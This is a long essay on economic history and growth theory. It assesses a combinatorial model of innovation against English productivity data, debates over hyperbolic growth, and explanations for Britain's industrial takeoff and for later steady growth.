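| 1800s–1850s | 0.74 | 1.34 | 2.08 |

Income per head rose by about 45 per cent in each of the first two periods, which accounts for the whole doubling. In the other 330 years or so before 1700, small gains and losses cancelled out. The first rise followed the Black Death, which left survivors with more land each. The second followed the Civil War, when the population was also falling, though only slightly.

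Income per head grew no faster in the early nineteenth century than in those two periods, but this time it grew while the population nearly doubled in fifty years. Broadberry concludes that the industrial revolution had less to do with faster growth than with avoiding periods of decline. That describes income per head reasonably well, but total output grew four times as fast in the early nineteenth century as in the early eighteenth.

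Economic historians once thought that Britain grew faster during the industrial revolution than these figures suggest. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the growth rates downwards, and Broadberry's average of 0.48 per cent a year for income per head between 1700 and 1870 is close to theirs. At that rate, income per head takes nearly 150 years to double. The revision implies that Britain was already fairly rich by the middle of the eighteenth century, so some of its growth must have happened earlier.

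Workers had also left farming earlier than people once thought. Farming employed 58 per cent of the English labour force in 1522, 37 per cent of the British labour force in 1759, and 24 per cent in 1841.

The acceleration is much clearer within industry. Output per industrial worker grew by 0.07 per cent a year between 1522 and 1700, then by 0.32 per cent up to 1759, 0.57 per cent up to 1801 and 1.23 per cent up to 1851. Over the last three of these periods, growth in output per farm worker slowed from 0.57 to 0.10 per cent a year, so the economy as a whole sped up less than industry did.

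### When productivity began to rise

A plague can raise income per head without any new technology, so testing these models requires an estimate of productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues infer productivity from wages and population, and they used the Black Death to measure how much wages rise when population falls. Between the 1340s and the 1360s, wages rose by roughly 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in population.

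"When Did Growth Begin?" allows average productivity growth to change twice. It estimates the date of the first change from the data, considering the decades between 1550 and 1800, and fixes the second at 1810. The most likely date for the first change is 1600, but this is less certain than the abstract suggests. The paper puts the probability that the change came before 1640 at 60 per cent, and before 1680 at 73 per cent.

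The size of the second change depends on how they treat land:

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% per decade | 4% per decade | 19% per decade |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, and land matters less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

They prefer the last version. Before coal, people got energy mainly from food, animal feed and firewood, all of which needed land. Coal supplied 11 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700 and 92 per cent in 1850. Total energy use in 1850 was 11 times its level in 1700. As land became less of a constraint, population growth pushed wages down less, so slower productivity growth is enough to explain why wages rose.

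However, the second version may be more relevant for testing a theory of technology, because the steam engine was an invention, and a model of invention ought to explain how it freed the economy from its dependence on land. Productivity growth after 1810 was between two and a half and five times as fast as before, depending on whether the estimate includes this effect.

The method can't show how abrupt the change was, because it assumes the date of 1810 and holds the average growth rate constant within each period. If a 1 per cent rise in population lowers income by 0.7 per cent, a rough calculation from Broadberry's figures gives productivity growth of 0.4 per cent a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, 1.0 per cent in the second half and 1.7 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth. The later figures are too high if land was already becoming less important, but the three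 together suggest a steady acceleration over a century or more.

The same calculation gives no productivity growth in the half-century after the Black Death, as Bouscasse and colleagues also found. But it gives about 0.4 per cent a year between the 1450s and the 1600s, when they found none. Their estimate uses daily wages, which fell as the population recovered, while income per head held up. Broadberry attributes the long-run gap between daily wages and income per head mainly to people working more days a year.

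When Broadberry accounts separately for extra work and education, productivity falls slightly between the 1450s and the 1640s. It then grows by 0.49 per cent a year up to the 1690s, faster than the 0.31 and 0.36 per cent of the next two periods. Both methods therefore date the start of sustained productivity growth to the seventeenth century, although they give different estimates of how much it sped up later.

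Clark's estimates, which also rely heavily on wages, are the main exception. They put English productivity no higher in the mid-1800s than in the 1400s. Bouscasse and colleagues found an error in the 2010 version of his series that made productivity appear to fall by about a fifth between 1540 and 1550. They estimate that productivity nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850.

### Earlier growth that faded

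Other economies had grown for several generations before England's did in the seventeenth century. The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls such episodes "efflorescences", and examples include ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch Republic.

Before the Black Death, Italy and Spain were substantially richer than England and the Netherlands. Italian and Spanish incomes rose again at times, but fell after each rise. The Dutch caught up with Italy after 1500 and then overtook it. Dutch growth later slowed, but the Netherlands, like Britain, kept most of its gains. By the middle of the nineteenth century, income per head in both countries was around $3,000, well above the level in Italy and Spain.

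Koppl and colleagues mention the evidence of high incomes in northern Italy but say it makes little or no difference to the overall picture. That is fair for a world average, to which northern Italy contributes little. But these episodes also show how growth can stop.

Incomes can fall even when people haven't forgotten any techniques. In the simplest Malthusian model, doubling people's income doubles the number of their surviving children. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that in England, doubling income raised population growth by only about 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to get halfway back to its old level. Because this response was so weak, productivity growth of 3 per cent per decade would eventually double wages if it continued. Once productivity growth stopped, population growth would slowly bring wages down again.

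A combinatorial model is therefore consistent with the falls in income. The end of progress is harder to explain, because a rich region with more things to combine should have been speeding up. Koppl and colleagues answer that the success rate P can fall when rulers seize what people make, as officials did in medieval China. They argue that this delays a takeoff but can't prevent it. But a model in which P varies can fit almost any regional history unless P can be measured independently.

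### Counting tools instead of output

Income estimates are of very little use for the time before farming, but archaeologists can count kinds of tool. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* gives rough figures for the first stone tools, ancient Mesopotamia and today. By these figures, variety doubled about once every 300,000 years up to Mesopotamian times, and has doubled about once every 250 years since.

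The three estimates are strong evidence that the growth of variety accelerated over the long run, because no plausible counting error could account for a thousandfold difference in doubling times. They don't show when the acceleration happened, because a smooth curve could pass through all three, and so could a line with a sharp corner at the invention of farming or at the industrial revolution.

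### One curve, several phases or a single change

Kremer's model and the TAP equation describe a single process that accelerates smoothly, apart from random variation. Hanson proposed instead that the world economy has gone through separate phases of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. He fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, which became dominant around 4900 BC. Under industry, it eventually doubles every 6.3 years.

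He joined the phases with the formula

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x is what the old phase alone would produce and y is what the new one would. If a is large, growth switches quickly from the old rate to the new one. If a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. The data gave a = 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry, so Hanson's own model makes the industrial revolution a slow transition.

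The transition between the two phases is so slow that they contribute equally only in 2020. The formula implies that the world economy grew by about 0.2 per cent a year in 1600, 0.5 per cent in 1700, 1.1 per cent in 1800 and 2.5 per cent in 1900. Growth over those three centuries would have looked much like a single accelerating curve. The formula gives 5.5 per cent for 2020, whereas growth in recent years has been about 3 per cent.

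Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola. But it has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has only two or three, so we would expect a closer fit.

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) also finds separate phases, but within each one productivity rises by a fixed amount per year rather than a fixed percentage. That amount increases around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The first two dates are close to those in the English estimates, and the third suggests that the change around 1800 was not the last of its kind.

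Garfinkel leans towards a third possibility, that the nature of growth changed once, over the few centuries around the industrial revolution. Farming societies depended on land and muscle power, most people in them couldn't read, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth. He accepts that growth accelerated when these things changed, but finds almost no evidence that the acceleration continued a trend that began with the first farmers.

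To test for such a trend, he fitted this equation to population estimates up to 1700:

growth rate = a · Pᵇ

where P is population. If b is 0, growth is exponential, and if b is 1 it is hyperbolic. His estimate of b lay between about −0.2 and 0.5, so the data before 1700 are compatible with no acceleration at all. He doesn't put much weight on this result, since he considers the data too poor to support either side.

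A modest error in the population estimate for AD 1 could account for the apparent acceleration in growth before the industrial revolution. In Kremer's data, population grew faster between AD 1 and 1500 than over the previous 10,000 years. But if about 230 million people were alive in AD 1, roughly a third more than the 170 million in the data, the growth rate was the same in both periods.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in an exchange with Garfinkel, accepted that the data from AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. But he thought this should make people less sure, not persuade them that a single change is more likely. A model with several phases has more adjustable numbers, so it should have to fit the data better to be equally believable. He also argued that growth has accelerated fairly continuously since 1500, the only period with reasonably good data, and that Hanson's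 phases fit this period badly.

Garfinkel replied that a change lasting several centuries would also look like continuous acceleration while it was under way. He pointed out that potatoes and maize reached Europe, Asia and Africa after 1500 and probably caused much of the population growth. The crops' arrival was a one-time event, so the growth it caused is weak evidence of any underlying trend.

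Garfinkel listed differences between farming and industrial societies. Christiano made the good point in reply that if many separate things affect growth, we would expect them to change at different times and produce a gradual acceleration, unless something made them change together. Garfinkel said they did seem to have changed within the same few centuries, though nobody has a satisfying explanation of why.

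They also disagreed about radiocarbon evidence. The number of dated remains from a region gives a rough idea of its past population, and several studies show a surge in growth when intensive farming began there. Garfinkel took this as support for distinct changes. Christiano suspected that researchers had dated the start of intensive farming from the population surge itself, which would make the match very weak evidence. Garfinkel admitted he didn't know whether they had.

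Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate was exactly proportional to the size of the economy (b = 1), although output reaches infinity in finite time for any b above zero. Roodman's own estimate for world output was 0.55, just above the top of Garfinkel's range for population. He also said that comparing curves by eye proves little, because any data would fit a model if the errors could be anything. But he accepted that growth may have come in bursts, since output in 1820 was higher than his smooth model predicted.

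Roodman knew of no simple equation that produces such bursts. The 2008 model by Kauffman, Thurner and Hanel comes fairly close because it has a critical number of goods. Combination can therefore produce a single abrupt change, although it doesn't in the TAP equation.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the early data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth, which seems about right. The data before 1500 fit a smooth curve about as well as they fit the alternatives, so they are weak evidence for any of them.

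### How sudden was it?

The English evidence allows a rough test of the smooth curve. On such a curve, the percentage growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before blow-up, so the ratio between growth rates at any two dates depends only on the blow-up date. If that date is 2030, productivity should have grown about 1.7 times as fast in 1835 as in 1700.

These dates are the midpoints of the last two periods that Bouscasse and colleagues studied. Their preferred estimates give a ratio of 2.5, and the version in which land stays equally important gives more than 5. To match those ratios, the curve would have to reach infinity in about 1925 and 1866, respectively. Britain's growth therefore seems to have sped up too sharply to fit a single curve that is still finite today.

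This is not decisive. Their preferred growth rates could be from 1 to 4 per cent per decade for the earlier period and from 3 to 8 per cent for the later one, so the later rate could be 1.7 times the earlier one. A country that leads the world can also speed up more than the world does. World output might have followed a smoother path while the fastest growth moved from one region to another.

Even in Britain, the change took many decades. At the growth rate of the early eighteenth century, total output would have doubled in about 140 years. The doubling time fell to about 58 years in the late eighteenth century and 34 years in the early nineteenth. Counting from the start of sustained productivity growth around 1600, the acceleration lasted about 250 years. On a graph covering the 200,000 years since modern humans appeared, 250 years fill about an eighth of one per cent of the width, so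 even a change this slow looks like a vertical line.

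## Can the model say why takeoff came in Britain, around 1800?

Koppl and colleagues say it was "largely accidental" that the takeoff happened in England around 1800, and deny that anything unique to that time and place caused it. They hope to deflate theories ranging from Calvinism to the supposed eugenic effects of English inheritance customs, and point out that none of these has become the consensus view.

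The TAP equation tracks a single stock of items and doesn't include geography, so nobody can use it to calculate the odds that Britain would take off first. "Accidental" here means only that the model doesn't explain the place. The model is more informative about the date.

### How much of the date was luck?

The worked example in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* gives a rough idea of how precisely the model can date the takeoff. It starts with 10 items and takes an expected 242 steps to blow up, with a corrected standard deviation of 11.5 per cent of that time. Suppose those steps cover the 200,000 years over which Koppl and colleagues say the same process has been at work. The standard deviation of the date is then about 23,000 years, or about 10,000 using the paper's uncorrected figure. With the corrected figure, a takeoff in 21,000 BC or AD 25,000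 would have been unremarkable, and even a century near the middle of the range has only roughly a one in 600 chance of containing the takeoff.

The spread in this illustration depends heavily on the chosen numbers. It falls to about 20,000 years if we start with 20 items, and rises to more than 100,000 if we start with two and combine only pairs.

Nearly all of this luck comes early, while the stock is small. By 2,000 years before the expected blow-up, the stock has hundreds of items, so short and long waits average out and the remaining standard deviation is about 140 years. A larger stock would reduce the standard deviation further.

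So if the model is right, the date of the takeoff depended heavily on luck in the Stone Age and very little on luck in the eighteenth century. By AD 1, only a change in the success rates could have moved the date by more than a century or two.

### What predation does to the success rate

Koppl and colleagues do allow for one such change. P, which multiplies every success rate, falls when people seize what others make. They cite a story in Petronius' *Satyricon* about a craftsman who shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. The emperor makes sure nobody else knows the secret, then has him killed for fear that the glass would make gold worthless. They argue that a lower P can only delay a takeoff.

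The expected time to blow-up is proportional to 1/P, so if a society is 1,000 years from takeoff and its P falls by 20 per cent, it has to wait 1,250 years instead. The extra 250 years would move a takeoff from 1800 to 2050, but they are only about 0.1 per cent of 200,000 years. This is why Koppl and colleagues can treat as a detail what most historians of the industrial revolution are trying to explain.

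The argument that bad institutions can only delay a takeoff doesn't require P to stay constant, but it fails if P keeps falling towards zero. If P halves every century, for example, all future centuries together are worth only 144 years at the original rate, so a takeoff that was 1,000 years away will almost certainly never come.

Predation may also increase as there is more to take. Mokyr's *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017) describes how riches attracted armies and tax collectors. Spanish soldiers and taxes devastated the prosperous southern Netherlands, and the wealth of Song China tempted the Jurchen and the Mongols. If people combine only pairs, and predation makes the success rate fall in inverse proportion to the size of the stock, growth is exponential rather than explosive. If people combine up to four things, the success rate would have to fall with the cube of the stock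 to have the same effect. Predation may never have risen that steeply, but Koppl and colleagues rule out the possibility by assumption when they hold the success rate, P, fixed.

### One stock of techniques or many?

If each society had its own stock, the society with the most to combine should have taken off first. In the year 1000 that was probably China, which had better technology than England and far more people. Diamond counts the fact that Britain took off first against the model. The historian Joseph Needham made a version of this puzzle famous: why did modern science develop in Europe, when China had long been better at putting knowledge of nature to practical use?

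But Britain also depended on techniques from abroad. Newcomen's steam engine used the discovery that air has pressure and that a vacuum can do work. Mokyr traces this knowledge from Naples through Torricelli's work in 1643 to Denis Papin, who built the first workable model of such an engine in the 1690s. *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (Allen, 2010) describes how British glassmakers imported the French method of making plate glass, with help from the French works. China and Korea had printing before Europe did, although it had more modest effects in those two countries, according to *The Coevolution of Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Mueller, 2023).

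Techniques didn't always spread easily from one place to another. In 1127 invaders dismantled a clock tower that the Chinese engineer Su Song had completed in 1094 and took the parts to their own capital, but Diamond reports that they could not put it back together.

Still, a largely shared stock of inventions fits the evidence better than separate ones, and Koppl and colleagues need to assume a shared stock because they fitted their model to world output. This assumption also removes the problem of China, since Europeans could use some of what people had invented there. But if Britain and France had much the same things to combine, the stock can't explain why Britain took off first. Regions would differ mainly in how often people tried new combinations and how often the results were profitable, which are the differences the rival theories try to explain.

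Britain had just over 1 per cent of the world's people in 1800. If everyone in the world had been equally likely to start the takeoff, Britain, like any other small country, would have been unlikely to come first. A theory that had given Britain a one-in-three chance beforehand would therefore have gained a lot of support when the takeoff happened there. But every account of why Britain came first dates from after the event, so none deserves that much credit.

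### Accounts that single out Britain

Allen argues that takeoff came in Britain because labour there was expensive and coal was cheap. He collected wages and prices from cities across Europe and Asia. In the late fifteenth century, building labourers earned much the same everywhere. By the eighteenth century, labourers in north-western Europe earned about four times the cost of keeping a family at bare subsistence, while those in much of Asia and of southern and central Europe earned only about enough to cover it. The Dutch were well paid too, but energy cost much more in Amsterdam than on the British coalfields. English coal cut a glassworks' fuel costs to a sixth of the French level.

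These prices affected which machines were worth building. The silk mill that the Lombe brothers built in Derby in 1715–19 was powered by an expensive water wheel. A Japanese mill of about 1870 used European-style machinery, but a man turned it with a crank, because labour there was cheap. In *The Industrial Revolution in miniature*, Allen calculates that the spinning jenny was profitable in Britain but not in France or India, so it was worth the cost of developing only in Britain. He writes in an article for VoxEU that even in Britain the new techniques were barely profitable at first. He traces the high wages to Britain's success in trade and, in *Why Britain industrialised when others did not*, to the captive markets of its empire.

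This account fits the combinatorial model better than the word "deflationary" suggests. Koppl and colleagues count only goods that are worth more than they cost to make, so the jenny was a success in Britain and a failure in France, although it had the same parts in both. Local prices therefore help determine the success rates, but some inventions also needed scientific knowledge. Cheap coal would not have produced a steam engine in 1400, when nobody knew about atmospheric pressure, and Allen accepts that science supplied a few essential ideas.

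Mokyr gives such ideas a much larger role. He shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on what sustained growth requires, and the prize organisation's summary, *Joel Mokyr* (2025), emphasises scientific explanations of why inventions work. Earlier inventors often didn't know why their techniques worked, which made the techniques hard to improve. His evidence is mostly case histories. Water power improved slowly for almost two thousand years, then quickly in the eighteenth century, when engineers began to use mathematics and better experiments. Gas lighting grew out of the chemistry of gases. But most of the new textile machines needed no science, and Mokyr concedes that either side can make a convincing case by picking its examples.

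Mokyr's account challenges the TAP equation more directly than Allen's. He holds that tinkering alone eventually runs into diminishing returns and growth stops. In the model's terms, the success rates would fall as people used up the easy combinations, until science raised them again. But his account better explains why growth took off in Europe than why it did so in Britain, since much of the science came from the Continent. He himself says that British inventors tended to find things that worked, and that French and German scientists explained why.

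Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the Glorious Revolution was decisive because it gave Parliament control over the Crown and made property safer. Their main evidence was that the government could borrow far more after 1688, and at lower interest. This shows that lenders trusted the state, but it is only indirect evidence about inventors. Allen objects that the French paid lower taxes than the English and that French property was arguably too secure. Irrigation projects in Provence failed because there was no legal way to force landowners to sell, whereas Parliament regularly overrode owners to build canals and roads. English productivity also probably began its sustained rise before 1688, so the new constitution may have helped growth to continue but is unlikely to have started it.

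### Diamond's case for inventors and entrepreneurs

Diamond mainly objects that the model leaves out human choice. P and the other success rates have fixed values, so nothing that inventors, voters or governments do can change the path. Diamond thinks Koppl and colleagues chose those values because they produce the right curve, without independent evidence for them.

Diamond then argues that if the success rates are fixed, people's choices don't matter, and if they depend on what people do, the plateau and the explosion are no longer guaranteed. P can vary a good deal without changing the general shape of the curve, so this objection is less damaging than it sounds. But Diamond is right that sufficiently bad institutions could reduce P to zero, and Koppl and colleagues can't call takeoff inevitable without ruling that out.

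They have also changed their position on institutions. In 2015 Koppl, Kauffman and two others called it "a central task" to find out which institutions and laws help entrepreneurs. Three years later, the takeoff in their model did not depend on any special institutions. The 2023 book dismisses institutions as a product of the same evolutionary process, but later concedes that weak property rights thwarted innovation in medieval China. It describes a favourable institutional environment as a first approximation that can be dropped when convenient.

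Diamond also distinguishes inventors, who make something work, from entrepreneurs, who get people to buy it. The model counts goods in the economy, and many inventions never become such goods. Frank Hursey discovered that zeolite, a common mineral, helps blood to clot. He wrote to ten companies and gave up after the only reply was a scornful rejection. Soldiers got the product, QuikClot, only because a salesman named Bart Gullong took it up and worked around the army officials who opposed it. In the eighteenth century Josiah Wedgwood developed better pottery, but it was likely to break on the bumpy roads, so he campaigned for a new road and a canal.

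Others had goals that existing parts could not achieve. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction before he knew of any element that could sustain one. He spent years looking for such an element, and helped to build the first reactor, which worked in December 1942. Diamond argues that such people don't merely combine the parts that already exist.

These stories show that determined people can change when an invention arrives, but not that it would never have arrived without them. One story suggests that it would have arrived anyway. In the 1890s the surgeon William Coley treated cancer patients by provoking their immune systems with bacteria, apparently curing some who had no other hope. The head of research at his hospital later banned the treatment. One researcher whom Diamond cites thinks this set immunotherapy back by half a century, a very long delay for people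 with cancer, but the idea did return, as Koppl and colleagues would predict.

Diamond lists several more facts that the model doesn't explain. Britain led France in industrial technology, although France had more people and science at least as good. Stalin's government imprisoned and killed inventors, and Soviet technology suffered. North and South Korea shared a language, a culture and a stock of technology until 1945, and the South is now far richer.

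The Koreas are the strongest of these cases because they started out so similar that a difference in the stock can't explain the gap, though a difference in P could. But they mainly show how institutions affect the use of techniques that others have already developed, rather than who develops them first. Diamond's comparison of patents is weaker evidence. In 2024 the US patent office received about 601,000 applications and the European Patent Office about 199,000, despite Europe's larger population. But European inventors can also apply to their national offices, and the American and European systems have different rules.

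Diamond attributes the industrial revolution to several causes, each of them necessary. They include property rights, limited regulation, inventors' ability to fund themselves, and respect for people who innovate. On this view, historians disagree partly because many of them are looking for a single cause. This explanation is plausible, but its support comes largely from the lives of individual inventors and entrepreneurs, which can't establish that each condition was necessary for a whole economy.

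### Was a takeoff bound to happen somewhere?

Koppl and colleagues can reply that they want to explain why there was a takeoff at all, while Allen and Diamond want to explain why it happened in Britain. According to Diamond, the 2023 book allows that rival theories may to "some degree" explain the takeoff's timing and location.

This reply works for location, since a model of the whole world's technology doesn't need to pick out one country. But the model only partly explains the timing. It can explain why nobody had an industrial revolution 50,000 years ago, when there was very little to combine. It can't explain why the takeoff came around 1800 rather than 1500 or 2100, because P was chosen to match that date.

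The reply also gives up most of the model's case against other explanations, because it doesn't rule out theories like Allen's. The model then counts only against the belief that there would have been no takeoff at all without Britain, or without Europe.

Mueller comes close to that belief. In Mueller's model, culture and institutions each have several traits that can switch on or off, and a change in one alters which versions of the other do well. Small differences at the start can lead to very different outcomes. The payoffs are invented, so the model shows only that history could be this sensitive to chance. Mueller also quotes Mokyr's judgement that there was "nothing inexorable" about the rise of European science, which might have stayed under the control of a repressive church if a few events had gone differently.

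Koppl and colleagues could answer that another country would then have industrialised later. The Dutch and the Belgians were as literate as the British, and they might have industrialised within a few generations if Britain had stayed agricultural. But Europe's growth might instead have faded, as Song China's did, and so might each later revival. With P fixed above zero and no net losses, the TAP equation rules out this second possibility by assumption.

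## Why did growth become steady after the takeoff?

In the TAP equation, growth keeps speeding up until the equation blows up, but growth in the leading economies stopped speeding up long ago. A graph in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows that average income in the United States has stayed close to a line of 2 per cent growth a year since 1870, apart from the Great Depression and the recovery from it.

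Steady growth conflicts badly with the equation. In the version that Koppl and colleagues fitted to world output, output per head is inversely proportional to the square root of the time left before it becomes infinite, so an economy growing at 2 per cent a year has only 25 years left. An economy at that point in 1870 would have been growing at 5 per cent a year by 1885, and its output would have become infinite in 1895. One country can depart from a world curve for a while, but hardly for 150 years.

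If anything, technical progress has slowed. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) cites estimates that US productivity grew by 1.89 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970 but by 0.40 per cent a year between 2004 and 2014.

A combinatorial explanation of the takeoff therefore needs a mechanism that later stops growth from accelerating. In the population explanation, that mechanism is the fall in birth rates. Economists who think of invention as combination have proposed three others.

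### Too many combinations to test

The oldest of the three explanations comes from *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998), which argues that growth is ultimately limited by our ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones. Thomas Edison, for example, tried thousands of materials before finding one that worked as a light bulb filament. Each trial took time and money, which the TAP equation leaves out.

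Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model compactly. In each period, people have H new combinations to test and spend a share s of total output Y on testing them. Each combination therefore gets sY/H. The chance that it succeeds is π(sY/H), which is zero if people spend nothing on it and rises with spending, up to some ceiling. So the number of useful new ideas is

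H · π(sY/H)

At first H is small, and people can test every combination thoroughly. The success rate is then close to its maximum, and the number of new ideas rises with H. Growth accelerates in this phase, as in the TAP equation.

Later, the number of combinations, H, is so large that each one gets almost none of the research budget, sY. For very small amounts, the chance of success is proportional to spending, so π(sY/H) is roughly c · sY/H, where c is a constant. Multiplying by H gives c · sY, so the number of new useful ideas depends only on the research budget. If each useful idea adds the same amount to what a given workforce and its capital can produce, output and the research budget grow in step with ideas, and growth settles at a constant percentage rate.

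The economist Matt Clancy gives a numerical example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. An economy starts with 100 ideas and tests every pair once, and 1 per cent of the pairs turn out to be useful new ideas. It then tests the new pairs that these ideas make possible, and so on.

| Period | Ideas | Pairs not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 |
| 2 | 210 | 11,000 |
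| 3 | 320 | 28,000 |
| 4 | 600 | 128,000 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 1.6 million |
| 6 | 17,600 | 153 million |

Suppose each test costs $1 million. US output in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. Testing every new pair would take less than a tenth of that output in period 5, but seven times that output in period 6. From then on, output limits the number of tests, so having more pairs makes no difference.

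The example also shows that Weitzman's model, unlike the TAP equation, can explode without unlimited retries. Nobody tests a pair twice, but each useful idea forms enough new pairs to keep the process going.

Weitzman's explanation for steady growth is plausible, but it doesn't fit the historical record very well. Tsur and Zemel's version of the model holds the workforce constant, and an economy with a larger workforce can pay for more research and so grows at a higher steady rate. If the workforce kept expanding, economic growth would keep accelerating. World population has risen fivefold since 1900, but growth hasn't kept accelerating.

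The model also implies that research spending needs to grow only as fast as incomes, which is enough to employ a constant number of researchers. But Bloom and colleagues, quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at the same rate. New ideas seem to be getting harder to find, contrary to the assumption behind steady growth in Weitzman's model.

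Tsur and Zemel's version also makes a takeoff less certain. People in their model choose how much to spend on research, and an economy that starts with too little capital eventually stagnates, even though it has combinations left to try. This doesn't happen in Koppl and colleagues' model because tinkering costs nothing there.

### Better combinations become rarer

Ideas in Weitzman's model are either useful or useless, but *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) lets them vary in quality. A recipe in Jones's model is any selection from N ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes, each with a random level of productivity. People use only the best recipe they have found, just as they gave up candles for light bulbs.

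As recipes accumulate, each new one is less likely to be an improvement. The newest of K recipes has a 1 in K chance of being the best so far, just as today has a 1 in K chance of being the hottest of the last K days if the climate isn't changing. One more ingredient doubles the number of recipes, but the new half contains only about 0.7 improvements on average, whether the total goes from a thousand to two thousand or from a billion to two billion. In the TAP equation, by contrast, the success rate stays the same however many combinations people have already tried.

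The size of the improvements depends on the distribution of productivity, especially its upper tail. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, very high values are extremely rare. Human height roughly follows this pattern, since a few people are two metres tall but nobody is three. The table assumes that productivity follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

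| Best productivity so far | Recipes needed, on average, to beat it | Ingredients that make that many recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 44 | 6 |
| 3 | 741 | 10 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 15 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 22 |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 77 |
| 20 | 3.6 × 10⁸⁸ | 295 |

In these models, growth becomes steady because new ingredients multiply the number of possible recipes very quickly, but better recipes also become rarer very quickly. Beating a productivity of 10 takes nearly 40 quadrillion times as many recipes as beating 5, but only three and a half times as many ingredients. At high levels, doubling productivity takes about four times as many ingredients, so if the number of ingredients grows by 4 per cent a year, productivity grows by about 2 per cent.

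The two effects balance only for some distributions. If the logarithm of productivity is normally distributed, rather than productivity itself, growth keeps accelerating. With the Gompertz distribution, which has a thinner tail than the normal distribution, productivity rises by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage, so the growth rate falls towards zero.

Clancy defends the normal distribution by noting that it arises when many random influences average out. But if those influences multiply one another, as they might when every part of a machine has to work, they produce the distribution that makes growth accelerate. We can't observe the productivity of all possible inventions, so we can't easily tell which distribution is right.

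Jones's evidence comes mainly from patents. In an older model by the economist Samuel Kortum, the tail is thick and a typical new idea is a large improvement, so growth stays steady with a constant number of new ideas each year. Consistent with that model, US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but they received 186,000 in 2019. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, became more than 20 times as common over about a century. These increases fit Jones's model, in which improvements are small and steady growth requires more of them every year.

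Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase, as Jones acknowledges, and the number of breakthrough patents hardly changed between 1950 and 1980. The pattern is also weak evidence for combination, because we would see the same pattern if a growing number of researchers made ever smaller improvements in some other way.

A more serious difficulty is that someone has to assess all those recipes. Clancy points out that 266 ingredients make about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. Jones replies that researchers can dismiss most recipes at once, such as chicken ice cream (the economist George Akerlof's example), and need to spend time only on promising ones. Chess grandmasters similarly ignore most possible lines of play.

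But chess grandmasters can ignore bad moves because similar positions tend to have similar merits. Jones's recipes have independent productivities, so a researcher can't use one recipe to judge another. If each recipe took even a little time to assess, the number that researchers needed to assess would grow faster than any exponential increase in researchers, and economic growth would fade.

### Searching part of what people know

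Agrawal and colleagues build their model around the difficulty of searching. If there are A known ideas, each researcher can draw on A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. With φ = 1/2, that is 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1 per cent, but only 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1 per cent. The share falls because nobody can keep up with everything, though search engines may raise φ.

This limit alone isn't enough to prevent an explosion. A thousand ideas still form 2^1000 combinations, and that number keeps growing faster than exponentially as knowledge grows. The model needs a second assumption, about how well researchers can search the combinations within their reach. If there are Z of these, each researcher makes discoveries in proportion to

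(Z^θ − 1)/θ

where θ measures the power to search. When θ is 1, doubling the combinations roughly doubles the discoveries. As θ approaches 0, the expression approaches the logarithm of Z, which is proportional to the number of ideas the researcher can reach. A researcher with so little power to search might take something that already works and change one component at a time.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls towards zero as knowledge grows. Growth then settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth. But if θ levelled off at any value above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit.

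Agrawal and colleagues expect θ to fall to zero because they think the number of combinations will eventually overwhelm any method of search. It seems right that nobody will ever search all of them, but steady growth requires θ to fall all the way to zero. If θ stays at 0.01, doubling the combinations raises discoveries by less than 1 per cent, so researchers find a rapidly shrinking share of what is there, and growth still explodes. Agrawal and colleagues also say their assumption appeals to them because it avoids unbounded growth, which is impossible in any reasonable model or actual economy. They have therefore assumed steady growth more than they have explained it.

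### A brake inside the TAP equation

Cortês and colleagues left to future work an inventor-limited version of the TAP equation, in which the equation itself would slow growth. They call it the logistic TAP equation, after the logistic equation of population biology, which slows growth by subtracting a term proportional to the square of the population to represent competition for resources. They ask only whether a similar term could moderate the later stages of the explosion.

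A simple version shows why this might not produce steady growth. Suppose that single items yield new ones at a rate aM, pairs yield them at a rate cM², and the brake removes bM²:

dM/dt = aM + (c − b)M²

If b is smaller than c, the stock still explodes, only later. If b is larger, the stock levels off at a/(b − c). It grows at a steady percentage rate only if b and c are exactly equal. If groups of three are also allowed, the number of triples grows with the cube of the stock and eventually outgrows the brake, unless growth has already stopped.

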